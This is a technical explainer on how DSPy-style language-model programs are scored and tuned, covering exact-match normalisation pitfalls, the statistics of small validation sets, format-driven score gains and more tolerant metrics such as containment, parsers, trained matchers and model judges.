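# Scoring and selecting language-model programs: exact match, labelled data splits and overfitting to the validation set

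## What a language-model program is and how it gets a score

A language-model program is software that calls a language model in one or more steps, with ordinary code passing text between calls. Examples include a customer-service bot that looks up an order before it replies and an agent that searches the web for an hour and then writes a report. Each call needs a prompt, the text given to the model, and small changes in its wording can change how often the program gets things right. Developers used to choose the wording by hand, trying a phrase and reading a few outputs. They can now leave much of this work to an optimiser, an algorithm that proposes new prompts, scores the resulting programs on a set of examples and returns the program with the highest score.

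DSPy is a widely used open-source framework for writing and tuning language-model programs. In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) likened writing prompts by trial and error to setting a classifier's weights by hand. With DSPy, the developer supplies the program, a few examples and a way of scoring outputs, and the framework works out the prompts.

### A program in two steps

A tutorial in DSPy's documentation builds a program, in about twenty lines of Python, that answers questions using Wikipedia. The first model call turns the question into a search query. Ordinary code sends that query to an index of Wikipedia abstracts and keeps the top passage. The second model call receives the question and the passage, writes out some reasoning and then gives an answer.

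Each of the two model steps is a module, meaning a step with its own prompt and declared inputs and outputs. A module can run more than once. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) used a program similar to the tutorial's on HotPotQA, a dataset of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Their version runs the query module twice, so that the second search can build on what the first one found, and then runs the answer module, so its two modules make three model calls. They describe each module's prompt as a template with open slots, and tuning as choosing the strings that fill them.

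Two of those slots matter most. The instruction is the text that states what the module should do. The demonstrations are worked examples of the module's own task, placed in the prompt for the model to imitate: for the query module, a question followed by a search query that served it well. (Some optimisers also retrain the model's weights, which is a different and more expensive business. The prompts are the concern here.)

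In *GEPA*, a paper named after the optimiser it introduced, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) started one query module with the instruction "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." Their optimiser turned this into roughly a page of advice. According to the new text, the first search tends to cover only one of the things the question is about, so the model should search for whatever is still missing. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the model should search for the region. The underlying model stayed the same. The version with the original instruction is the seed program, from which tuning starts, and every version the optimiser tries is a candidate.

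Demonstrations usually come from the program itself. The optimiser runs the program on some examples and, where the final answer is right, saves the text that went into and out of each module. Nobody has to write example search queries by hand, which is why Khattab and colleagues could typically assume labels only for the program's final output, if any. However, a right answer is weak evidence that the search query was good, because the model may already have known the answer.

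### Labelled examples, the metric and the score

A labelled example is an input paired with the output that a person wants for it, such as the question "What is the capital of France?" and the answer "Paris". In DSPy, it is a record with named fields. DSPy's *Data* guide explains that the developer marks some fields as inputs and the remaining fields count as labels. The program receives only the inputs. If the developer marked the answer field as an input by mistake, the model would see the answer and the program's score would be meaningless.

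The metric is a function that takes a labelled example and the program's output and returns a number, by convention between 0 and 1. For short factual answers, the simplest metric is exact match, which returns 1 if the output and the label are the same string (usually after tidying capitals and punctuation) and 0 otherwise. Other metrics return fractions, and some need no label. DSPy's tutorial *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* uses a metric that returns 0 if a haiku names its season outright and 1 if it does not. A program running on a small model scored 30% on this metric before tuning, which is unsurprising because its prompts did not mention the rule.

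In the question-answering program, the metric applies only to the final answer. A good search query followed by a wrong answer scores 0, and so does a bad query followed by an honest "I don't know". To improve the query module, an optimiser has to infer from these scores which module was at fault.

A program's score is the average of the metric over a set of examples. Write Φ for the program, *D* for a set of *n* examples, *x* for an input, *y* for its label and μ for the metric:

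$$\text{score}(\Phi, D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu\big(\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

When μ returns only 0 or 1, the score is the program's accuracy, the share of examples it gets right. A program that gets 11 of 16 examples right scores 68.75%.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues define the optimiser's task as finding the prompts that maximise this average. Agrawal and colleagues instead define it as maximising the metric's expected value over all tasks of that kind, including ones nobody has collected yet. The second definition is closer to what a developer wants, since users will also ask questions that aren't in the file, but only the average can be computed. Many of the problems in prompt tuning arise because the average and the expected value can differ.

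### What happens during an evaluation run

In DSPy, a tool called `Evaluate` computes the score from a program, a list of examples and a metric. It runs the program on each example's input fields, then passes the example and the program's output to the metric, which returns a number. It can run several examples at once. At the end, it reports the average of these numbers as a percentage, along with a list of every example, its output and its score.

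Scoring an example can fail because the search server times out, the model produces text that the program cannot parse, or the metric contains a bug. `Evaluate` gives the failed example a default score of 0 and continues, and the developer can limit the number of such errors allowed. DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation* gives the reason: a developer should not lose the results of 999 examples because one failed.

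Scoring a crash as zero is sensible, but the average then treats it the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a program answers 12 of 16 examples correctly, gets 2 wrong and crashes on 2. Its reported score is 75%, but it scored about 86% on the 14 examples that ran. If it crashed because it could not parse the model's output, 75% is the fair figure, because a user would have got no answer either. If the search server was down for a minute, the server caused the 11-point drop, and a candidate that the optimiser tested during that minute may lose to a worse one. Crashed examples appear with an empty output in the per-example list, but they can't be identified from the percentage alone.

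### Three sets of examples

Developers split their labelled examples into three sets that do not overlap. The optimiser uses the training set to make candidate programs and chooses among them by their scores on the validation set. Developers use the test set only to score the final program, after tuning is finished.

These sets can be quite small. For HotPotQA, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had a generous 500 training examples and 2,000 test examples. DSPy's guide to optimisation recommends at least 300 examples for training and validation together but says 30 can already bring substantial value. Recent work often uses sets near the lower end. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that used 24 validation tasks, followed by a check on 500 held-out ones. The experiments in *MAGE* (2026) used 30 examples for tuning and 50 for testing, so each test question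 accounted for 2 points of accuracy.

### How far one score can be off

With sets of this size, the choice of questions can substantially affect the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The program has some true accuracy *p* on the whole pool, and its score on the sample is an estimate of *p* that varies from sample to sample.

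For right-or-wrong scoring, the size of the error follows from school probability. Each question behaves like a toss of a coin that comes up "right" with probability *p*, and one such toss has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent tosses has that variance divided by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy:

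$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a program whose true accuracy is 70%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21. The range in the last column extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 70%, and the accuracy measured on about 95 of every 100 samples should fall within it.

| Examples | Standard error (points) | Where the score will usually fall |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.5 | 48% to 92% |
| 24 | 9.4 | 52% to 88% |
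| 50 | 6.5 | 57% to 83% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 61% to 79% |
| 400 | 2.3 | 66% to 74% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 68% to 72% |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so going from 16 examples to 400 takes 25 times as many labels but cuts the error only by a factor of five. A real 5-point improvement from a new prompt is useful, but on 50 examples it is smaller than the standard error of a single score.

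Real runs show swings of this kind. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports an experiment that scored the same unmodified seed program on several validation sets of 16 items each, drawn from TREC, a dataset for sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for. The program's validation score ranged from 30 points below its held-out accuracy to 7 points above it. A 30-point miss is about 2.4 standard errors even at 50% accuracy, where the standard error is largest (12.5 points), so one of those sets was an unlucky draw, and someone tuning on that set alone could not have known it.

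The choice of questions adds noise to a score, and so does the model, which usually picks its words with some randomness. The same program can therefore answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the noise from the choice of questions data noise and the noise from the model's randomness prediction noise. Their variances add up to the total variance. When the program answers each question once, the formula above already covers both. Running the program several times on every question and averaging the results reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. Miller works through a case in which the program's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two thirds of the variance then comes from prediction noise and one third from data noise. Answering each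 question four times cuts the total variance in half, but no number of repeats can remove the third that comes from data noise.

A score that stays steady over repeated runs on the same examples can still be far from the true accuracy. Wang gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, the standard error of each score is 5 points, so a gap of 2 is no reason to prefer the second model.

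The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws, but many datasets ask several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test of this kind, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping, compared with 0.44 without it. The formula also requires the true *p*, which is unknown, so people use the observed score instead. With small sets this can give nonsense, such as a standard error of zero for a program that gets 16 out of 16.

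Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers normal-curve intervals of this kind unrealistic for the small custom test sets that many developers use, and offers software that picks a better method based on sample size. The software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples. The simple formula is still good enough for a rough idea of how much a score might vary, and using it would improve on common practice. Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

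This arithmetic covers one program and one score, and it assumes the individual marks are correct. An exact-match metric can mark a reasonable answer wrong. It returns 0 when it compares "Paris, France" with the label "Paris", and adding more examples won't fix that. The arithmetic also doesn't determine which examples to use for which job. That choice matters because a program may do well on a question simply because the optimiser copied that question and its answer into the prompt. Finally, an optimiser may collect dozens of scores, each off by 11 points in either direction if the validation set has 16 examples, and the arithmetic doesn't cover what happens when it keeps only the best one.

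## Exact match: how the comparison works and where it goes wrong

Some of exact match's scoring errors come from how programmers normalize the two strings before comparing them. DSPy's version is a function called `answer_exact_match`, and its source code is public, so readers can work out how it scores any pair of strings.

### The comparison step by step

The function compares the `answer` field of the labelled example with the `answer` field of the program's output. It ignores the output's other fields, so a program can reason at any length in one of them. The label can be one string or a list of acceptable strings. According to DSPy's documentation, an answer is right if it matches any string in the list.

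Before comparing, the function normalises both strings, meaning that it rewrites them in a standard form so that a stray capital or comma doesn't cost the program a mark. A copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and software, does this in five steps:

1. It converts the text to a Unicode form called NFD. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and NFD always uses the two-part version.
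2. It changes capitals to lower case.
3. It deletes punctuation, meaning the 32 marks and symbols on an English keyboard.
4. It deletes "a", "an" and "the" wherever they stand alone as words.
5. It reduces each run of spaces to one space and trims the ends.

The function then returns true if the two results are identical. "The Eiffel Tower." and the label "Eiffel Tower" both become "eiffel tower", so they match. The order of the steps matters in a few cases. The function removes punctuation before articles, so "a.m." becomes "am", whereas the reverse order would reduce it to "m".

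The clean-up leaves some typographic differences that can make correct answers fail. NFD separates an accent from its letter but does not remove it, so "Beyonce" does not match "Beyoncé". Step 3 deletes only keyboard punctuation, not curly apostrophes or long dashes, so a name typed with a curly apostrophe does not match the same name typed with a straight one. Deleting a hyphen also joins the words on either side, so "s-block" becomes "sblock" and no longer matches "s block". In *AusClinBench*, a test of how well models know Australian medical rules, Epstein (2026) found answers marked wrong because the model had written the range "2-6" with an en dash and the label had a hyphen. Those answers would also fail with DSPy's normaliser, which turns the label into "26" but leaves the en dash in the model's answer.

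### Where the rules came from

The normalisation comes from the scoring script of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a 2016 collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The *squad* page in the manual for AllenNLP, a language-research library, describes the script's normaliser as lower-casing the text and removing punctuation, articles and extra whitespace. DSPy's developers added the Unicode step.

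The rules suited SQuAD. Every answer in its first version was a stretch of text from the passage, and the systems of the time answered by choosing where to start and stop copying. Two good answers might differ by a leading "the" or a trailing comma, which the script removed, or by a few words at either end, which it didn't. That is why people don't score 100% either. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) cites a human exact-match score of 86.8% on SQuAD 2.0, a later version that added questions with no answer in the passage.

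Other benchmarks adopted the same scoring, including some that gave the system no passage to copy from. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024), a survey of question-answering datasets, covers ten short-answer datasets from 2013 to 2019. Six of them use exact match together with F1, and so does HotPotQA. Exact match is still in use. *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) used it to compare two designs of tool-using agent on six benchmarks and four models, and the new design scored higher in 16 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and model.

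### Word overlap: the `frac` option

`answer_exact_match` has an option called `frac`, which is 1 by default. If the developer sets it lower, the function requires enough word overlap instead of identical strings. It measures the overlap with token F1, where a token is one word of the normalised string.

Let *p* be the number of tokens in the program's answer, *r* the number in the label and *s* the number they share. Precision is the share of the answer's tokens that appear in the label, and recall is the share of the label's tokens that appear in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

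$$P = \frac{s}{p}, \qquad R = \frac{s}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2s}{p+r}$$

If there are several labels, the function returns true if the highest F1 is at least `frac`. Suppose the label is "Gospel of Luke" and the program answers "in the Gospel of Luke". After normalisation the answer has four tokens, the label has three and they share three, so F1 is 6/7, or 0.86. The function therefore accepts the answer with `frac=0.8`, although exact match would reject it.

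The F1 threshold also determines how many extra words an answer can contain. If the answer contains all *r* words of the label plus *k* extra words, F1 is 2*r*/(2*r* + *k*). At a threshold of 0.5, the answer can contain up to two extra words for each word in the label. With the label "Paris", the answer "Paris, France" scores 0.67 and passes. "The capital of France is Paris" has four extra words after the article is removed, so it scores 0.33 and fails.

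F1 doesn't depend on word order, and it weights every word equally, so "not" counts as much as "of". The HotPotQA variant of F1, which DSPy includes, handles one case of this. If either the prediction or the reference answer normalises to "yes", "no" or "noanswer" and the two differ, the score is 0 regardless of overlap.

### Errors in both directions

The table below shows what the published code returns for twelve pairs. Some of the correct answers come from earlier studies. The ones about Beijing's former name, Michael Jordan and virtual reality are from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023). The date is from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), and the fraction is from *PoTRE* (2026), a paper on reasoning methods whose appendix discusses correct answers that exact match rejected.

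| Label | Program's answer | Is it right? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking | Jicheng | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1995 | Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995. | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| a virtual reality simulator | a virtual reality world | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| 8 September 2010 | September 8, 2010 | yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | 7/5 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | -5 | no | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3.5 | 35 | no | 1 | 1.00 |
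| C++ | C# | no | 1 | 1.00 |
| A | (empty) | no | 1 | 0 |
| not guilty | guilty | no | 0 | 0.67 |
| 8 September 2010 | 8 September 2011 | no | 0 | 0.67 |
| George W. Bush | George H. W. Bush | no | 0 | 0.86 |

The false rejections have different causes and need different repairs. "Jicheng" is another old name for Beijing that is missing from the list of labels, and adding it would fix only that question. The Jordan answer is a full sentence, which a program can avoid by giving only the date. Accepting the reordered date and the fraction requires comparison code that parses dates and numbers. The virtual-reality pair is a paraphrase, and no list of rules covers paraphrases in general.

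Token F1 helps with some of these and makes others worse. At a threshold of 0.5, the reordered date passes, but so does the date with the wrong year, and "guilty" is accepted as a match for "not guilty". The Jordan sentence still fails. Moving the threshold can't solve this, because both right and wrong answers in the table have F1 scores from 0 to 1.

The third normalisation step causes the false acceptances for numbers because it deletes decimal points and hyphens typed as minus signs, along with commas. It keeps the typographic minus sign (−), which is not on the keyboard. If the label is "-5", the function therefore accepts "5" but rejects "−5".

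The normaliser treats the option label "A" as an article and removes it, leaving an empty string. An empty answer therefore matches the label, as does "The" or a question mark. On a four-option test with the correct letters spread evenly, a program that always returned an empty answer would score 25%. With `frac` below 1, a correct "A" scores 0 because the F1 code returns 0 when the two sides share no tokens, so a perfect program could not get above 75% on the same test. According to a comment in the code on Hugging Face, SQuAD 2.0 gives full marks when both sides are empty, but DSPy's developers chose otherwise for uniformity.

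In SQuAD 2.0, a system declines to answer by returning an empty string. Sekharan and colleagues therefore recorded whether the model had declined before normalising any answers. They then checked 20,000 answers and found none in the wrong category.

### Where exact match is sound

Exact match works when the right answer has one spelling, or a few that the developer can list. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) considers it suitable for multiple choice, yes-or-no questions and short, unambiguous names. The review adds that accepting a pool of synonyms makes the metric less rigid but requires more labelling. DSPy's *Metrics* guide similarly suggests exact match for simple classification and short answers, and says that most applications produce longer output and need a different metric.

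Exact match works best for classification with fixed labels, provided that normalisation keeps the labels distinct. A developer can check this by running every label through the normaliser and confirming that no two come out the same and none comes out empty. For example, if a program sorts people by income into "<=50K" and ">50K", both labels normalise to "50k", so every answer would count as right and every candidate program would score 100%. For labels that contain symbols, it is safer to use the simple example metric in the same guide, which lowercases both strings and compares them. It keeps "C++" distinct from "C#" and treats "A" as a letter rather than an article, but it rejects an answer with a trailing full stop.

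Exact match also works for whole numbers without a sign, and the normaliser correctly treats "1,000" and "1000" as equal. For negative numbers and decimals, it is better to convert both answers to numbers before comparing them. Exact match also ignores the size of an error. Abbood et al. (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, found that models' most common mistake on questions about time was to be off by one. Some models with low exact-match scores had small errors on average, and some with high scores had large ones. If a near miss is useful to the people asking, the metric should measure how far the answer is from the correct one.

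Multiple-choice tasks also need a parser that finds the chosen letter in the model's output. *PoTRE* lists outputs that a plain comparison fails to match, including "Option I" where the label is "I" and the full text of an option where the label is "B". A parser can handle all of these, but it can also fail on forms its writer didn't foresee, so someone has to check it. One measure that helps is the response error rate in *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), which compares how models perform in English and Bengali. This is the share of outputs that don't begin with any of the valid answers for that question. These outputs can't score under the paper's version of exact match, even if the model chose the right option. A developer who finds a rate of 20% should read those outputs before trusting the accuracy figure.

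### How often exact match misjudges free text

In one of the best-known measurements, Kamalloo and colleagues collected twelve systems' answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short answers. This gave them 1,490 different question-and-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged each pair without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled the 202 disagreements.

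Every system's accuracy was higher under human judgement than under exact match, by 24 points on average. The largest increase was for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, with no examples in its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 12.6% to 71.4%. With examples in its prompt, InstructGPT ranked first under human judgement, replacing the system that ranked first under exact match. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.23 between exact match and the human judges.

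The researchers then sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. About half (50.3%) expressed the same meaning as a label in different words. Another 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly. In 15.0%, the answer was either more or less precise than the label, like "1960" for "July 4, 1960". The remaining 14% were rejected because the question was ambiguous or the label was wrong, which better string handling can't fix.

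These 2023 results come from models that have long been superseded, and InstructGPT's figure of 59 points reflects its tendency to answer in full sentences. Such rejections still happen, but their number depends heavily on how tightly the program controls the form of the answer. Sekharan and colleagues used an optimiser-tuned prompt and forced each model to return only an identifier and the extracted answer. On 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% on exact match and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.7%.

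For questions that had an answer in the passage, 888 of Claude's answers and 599 of Gemini's matched no label. In one example of strict labelling, a puzzle about a round trip through the sites of Milan, the three labels differ only in how much of the sentence they include, and a correct rewording of the trip scores 0. A separate model, GPT-6 Luna, judged every failed answer. Given the labels, it accepted 35.5% of Claude's failures and 41.2% of Gemini's as equivalent in meaning. Given the passage instead and asked whether the answer was complete and supported, it accepted 95.3% and 94.0%. Exact match therefore understated Claude's accuracy by about 3 points under the stricter test and about 8.5 under the more lenient one. No human checked the judge's decisions, and one model made all of them, so the range is a better guide than either end.

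The paper also reports that Claude overtakes Gemini, 92.8 to 91.7, when the judge compares answers with the labels, but that reversal depends on partial credit. The judge gave most of the failed answers between 0.80 and 0.94 for adding or omitting something that mattered, and Claude had more of them. If only answers scoring at least 0.95 count as right, Gemini stays ahead, 89.1% to 88.4%.

Epstein found the problem in AusClinBench, a test that was already running. The test gives each model a question with and without the text of the relevant medical rule. In an early release, 168 pairs of answers were marked wrong both times. Many of these apparent reasoning failures were correct answers worded differently from the label, such as "the entire limb" for "entire_limb". DSPy's normaliser would also reject that answer, because it deletes the underscore and joins the label's words. Epstein rewrote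 nine of the questions as multiple choice and ran every model on them again. The double failures on those nine fell from 107 to 16, and the models' scores on the whole test rose by between 0.3 and 4.8 points.

Some of that fall may have come from the options, since recognising an answer in a list is easier than recalling it, and Epstein says the data can't separate the two effects. A normaliser that handled case, underscores, dashes and leading articles would have produced a match for only 25 of the 107, and most of the others were paraphrases. In the current release, the same normaliser would produce a match for 20 of the 458 wrong answers to questions that still have free-text labels. Epstein concludes that the remaining penalty is small, but 20 is probably a lower bound, since the normaliser caught only about a quarter of the earlier cases.

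A wrong label causes exact match to reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones. Epstein took one label, the length of a preventive treatment for rheumatic fever, from a 2017 review that a newer guideline had replaced. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current figure and were marked wrong, while eight gave the old one and were marked correct.

### Prompts that only look better

These errors matter more when the score guides a search over prompts, because a prompt's wording affects the form of the answer at least as easily as its content. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of models' well-known sensitivity to wording comes from these errors. They wrote twelve prompt templates for each task, phrasing the same content differently, and ran seven models on six benchmarks. They scored the answers both by a conventional method and with a language-model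 judge that was given the question, the label and the answer.

The conventional methods differed from exact match but were similarly rigid. For multiple choice, the scorer took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, regardless of what the model would have written. For questions about stories, it used token F1, which gives "Fifty years" a score of only 0.5 against "50 years". With conventional scoring on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a small Google model called Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the twelve templates. With the judge, the mean was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point.

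Someone who started from the worst template and searched for a better one would have found a gain of 65 points, nearly all of it due to the scoring. The rigid scoring also made the ranking of models unstable. Across pairs of templates, the average rank correlation among four open models was 0.30 under the rigid scoring and 0.92 under the judge.

When answers have a formal structure, good parsing code is enough, without a model judge. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the conventional scorer was a program that simplifies algebraic expressions and tests whether two are equal. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's, with correlations of 0.96 for both.

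Wording still had some effect. Three students marked 600 answers for each benchmark, covering 50 questions under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. For the rest, the result depended on the template, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this happened for 48% of the questions. These differences largely cancelled out in the average. The templates were plain paraphrases, not designed to help the model, so the experiment doesn't rule out gains from a prompt that contains useful advice.

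An optimiser can raise an exact-match score without improving the answers, for example by proposing an instruction such as "reply with the name only". Demonstrations can have the same effect without any instruction about form. The optimiser keeps only runs that the metric marks as right, so under exact match a run that ends in "Paris" goes into the prompt and a run that ends in "The capital of France is Paris" does not. Every demonstration then shows a short answer in the label's style, and the model imitates it.

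Kamalloo and colleagues give the clearest measurement of such an effect, though they weren't studying optimisers. They ran InstructGPT first with no examples in its prompt, then with 64 question-and-answer pairs drawn at random from the training data.

| InstructGPT's prompt | Exact match | Human judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 58.8 |
| 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 41.9 |
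| Gain | 21.3 | 4.4 | |

The examples added about 64 right answers out of 301 by exact match but about 13 by human judgement, so roughly four fifths of the apparent gain was in the form of the answers. Each human-judged score has a standard error of around 2.5 points, so even the 4.4-point gain by human judgement could be partly luck.

Retraining a model's weights raises the same question. Sekharan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 87,000 SQuAD examples, and its exact-match score rose from 56.9% to 90.9%. From their counts, 19.6 points came from declining to answer unanswerable questions, and 14.5 came from answerable ones. Before training, 1,647 of the model's answers to answerable questions matched no label. The researchers didn't send those answers to the judge, so nobody knows how many were already right.

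A looser metric can accept answers that hedge. With `frac=0.5` and the label "Paris", the answer "Paris or Lyon" has an F1 of exactly 0.5 and passes. A prompt that led the model to name two candidates whenever it was unsure would score better than one that led it to choose, so an optimiser that used only the scores would select the hedging prompt.

An improvement in answer format can be useful. If the next piece of code looks the answer up in a database, it needs "Paris" rather than a sentence, so a program that learns to return only the name has improved. If a person reads the answer, the change matters little. Either way, one instruction in the seed prompt could probably have produced much of the same gain without a search.

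### Testing where a gain came from

To separate the two kinds of gain, a developer can rescore the seed program and the tuned program with a more tolerant metric, on examples that the optimiser never used. The developer can apply this metric to the outputs that `Evaluate` has already listed, without rerunning either program.

Write *E* for a program's exact-match score and *T* for its score under the tolerant metric. The exact-match gain splits into two parts:

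$$E_{\text{tuned}} - E_{\text{seed}} = \underbrace{(T_{\text{tuned}} - T_{\text{seed}})}_{\text{better answers}} + \underbrace{(T_{\text{seed}} - E_{\text{seed}}) - (T_{\text{tuned}} - E_{\text{tuned}})}_{\text{better format}}$$

The second part is how much the gap between the two metrics has narrowed. For InstructGPT, the gap fell from 58.8 points to 41.9, so the 21.3-point gain splits into a first part of 4.4 points and a second part of 16.9. If the tolerant metric were perfect, the first part would be the gain in ability.

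Suppose a developer has 50 such examples. The seed program gets 20 right by exact match and 32 by the tolerant metric, and the tuned program gets 33 and 34. The gain is 26 points by exact match but only 4 points, or two questions, by the tolerant metric. With a sample this small, the sensible next step is to read the outputs on which the two metrics disagree. There are at least 13 here, which takes a few minutes.

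The tolerant metric can be quite simple. For short factual answers, it can check whether the label appears anywhere in the output, which Malin and colleagues call lexical match. This accepts a correct answer given in a full sentence, but it would also accept "not guilty" for the label "guilty". Another option is to write each label as a pattern that allows known variants. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this on an older set of questions whose labels were already patterns. Scoring with these patterns ranked the systems in the same order as human judges did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but still understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. Trained matchers and language-model judges accept more kinds of variation but make their own errors.

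A tolerant metric can overrate the seed program. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT to judge its own answers, it scored 77.1% without examples and 67.8% with 64 examples, a drop of 9 points where human judges had found a gain of 4. Without examples the model wrote long answers, some with unsupportable claims, and the judge accepted 30 of the 47 such answers that people had marked wrong. A tuned program usually writes shorter answers than its seed, so a metric that favours long answers will hide some of the improvement.

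A developer can avoid part of the problem by specifying the answer format before tuning starts. The seed prompt can ask for the name, date or label alone and give one example of the expected form. The developer then records that version's exact-match score as the baseline, so if the optimiser adds 10 points, the gain is over a program that already had formatting instructions.

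## Metrics for free text and how to check them

A customer-service reply or a paragraph of medical advice can be right in many wordings, so it needs a more flexible metric than exact match. The options range from a string search, which takes almost no compute, to a second language model that scores each answer, which adds at least one model call per score.

### Searching the output for the label

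The simplest option is containment, which returns true if the label appears anywhere in the program's output. It accepts "The capital of France is Paris" for the label "Paris". DSPy's `answer_passage_match` function applies the same idea to retrieval. It returns true if any retrieved passage contains an acceptable answer, so it measures the search step and ignores the final answer.

In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) used containment as a baseline on 7,500 answers to factual questions and found that it accepted only 11 wrong ones. Its agreement with three human graders was still weak, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.28 to 0.61 across sixteen pairings of model and dataset. Kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Nearly all of containment's errors were rejections of correct answers that were worded differently from the reference,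 such as "atomic bomb" for "nuclear weapon".

Nobody had tuned those models to satisfy containment, though. Containment rewards hedging, as a loose F1 threshold does, and it doesn't limit how many candidates an answer can list. Capping the answer's length removes most of the incentive to hedge. Short labels cause a separate problem, because a plain substring search finds "5" inside "1995". Searching for whole words fixes this.

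### Comparing values

For numbers, dates and formulas, a parser finds the answer in the output, converts it and the label to a standard unit, and returns true if the difference is within a tolerance. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) show why this is needed in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. In their example, a question about rising sea levels has the label "50–140 cm", and the answer "0.5–1.4 m" gets a token F1 of 0 even though it is the same range.

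A parser makes mistakes when text doesn't fit its patterns. If it can't read "about half a metre", it usually returns false, so a prompt that makes the model write digits will look like an improvement. The tolerance also has to suit the question. A tolerance of 1% is reasonable for a city's population, but for the year 2010 it would accept anything from 1990 to 2030.

Whether an answer is correct sometimes depends on what the question asks for. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts marking rules from quiz competitions to machine answers. Under its rules, "1945" is correct when the question asks what year the Second World War ended, although the label is "Sep 2, 1945". "18 feet" is wrong when the question asks how tall a giraffe can grow, because the label is a range, "16-20 feet". A parser given only the answer and the label can't tell these cases apart.

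### Small trained classifiers

Before large models were commonly used to grade answers, researchers trained small ones to decide whether two answers were equivalent. Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements on answers to SQuAD questions that matched no label. An answer passed if it gave at least the relevant information in the label and added nothing misleading or excessive. A fuller answer than the label can therefore pass, even though the two differ in meaning, but "rain" fails when the label is "infrequent rain".

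They used 9,090 of these examples to train a matcher called BEM on BERT, a small language model from 2018. BEM takes the question, the label and the program's answer and returns a score, which is compared with a threshold to accept or reject the answer. It agreed with the human raters on 89.7% of test pairs, against 82.9% for token F1 with a tuned threshold. Including the question helped, since "secondary school" can stand for "secondary school teachers" only if the question asked about teachers. Adding the source passage made the matcher slightly worse. Over the whole SQuAD development set, BEM's accuracy estimate for each of three systems was within 1.4 points of the human-judged accuracy, while exact match was 7 to 12 points too low.

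These results didn't carry over to a different kind of question. In *CFMatch*, Li and colleagues graded 1,688 answers from ROPES, a dataset about cause and effect, and BEM's grades differed from theirs on 702 (42%). BEM marked "more" correct when the answer was "less", and "Wednesday" correct when it was "Thursday", presumably because such words appear in similar contexts and the model treats them as similar. Token F1 with a threshold of 0.5 differed from their grades on only 51 answers, since pairs like these share no words.

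The same group then built a classifier based on the quiz rules that needs less computing. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) predicts the question type and the rule that applies, then feeds both into a simple statistical model along with the word overlap. In the paper's example, "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have a token F1 of 0.5, but the first is right for a "who" question and the second is too vague for a "when" question. PEDANTS graded 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor. GPT-4 agreed best with people, but took 140 minutes and cost about $120 at the prices of the time. PEDANTS fails on words that weren't in its training data, so it may not match "cold" with "chilly".

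The paper's much-quoted figure of 90% is the share of exact match's errors that were rejections of correct answers. The researchers drew a random sample of 63 cases in which exact match disagreed with human graders, and in 56 of them exact match had rejected a correct answer. The figure doesn't mean that reference lists miss 90% of correct answers.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge receives the question, the program's output, grading instructions and usually a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a number. DSPy includes two such judges.

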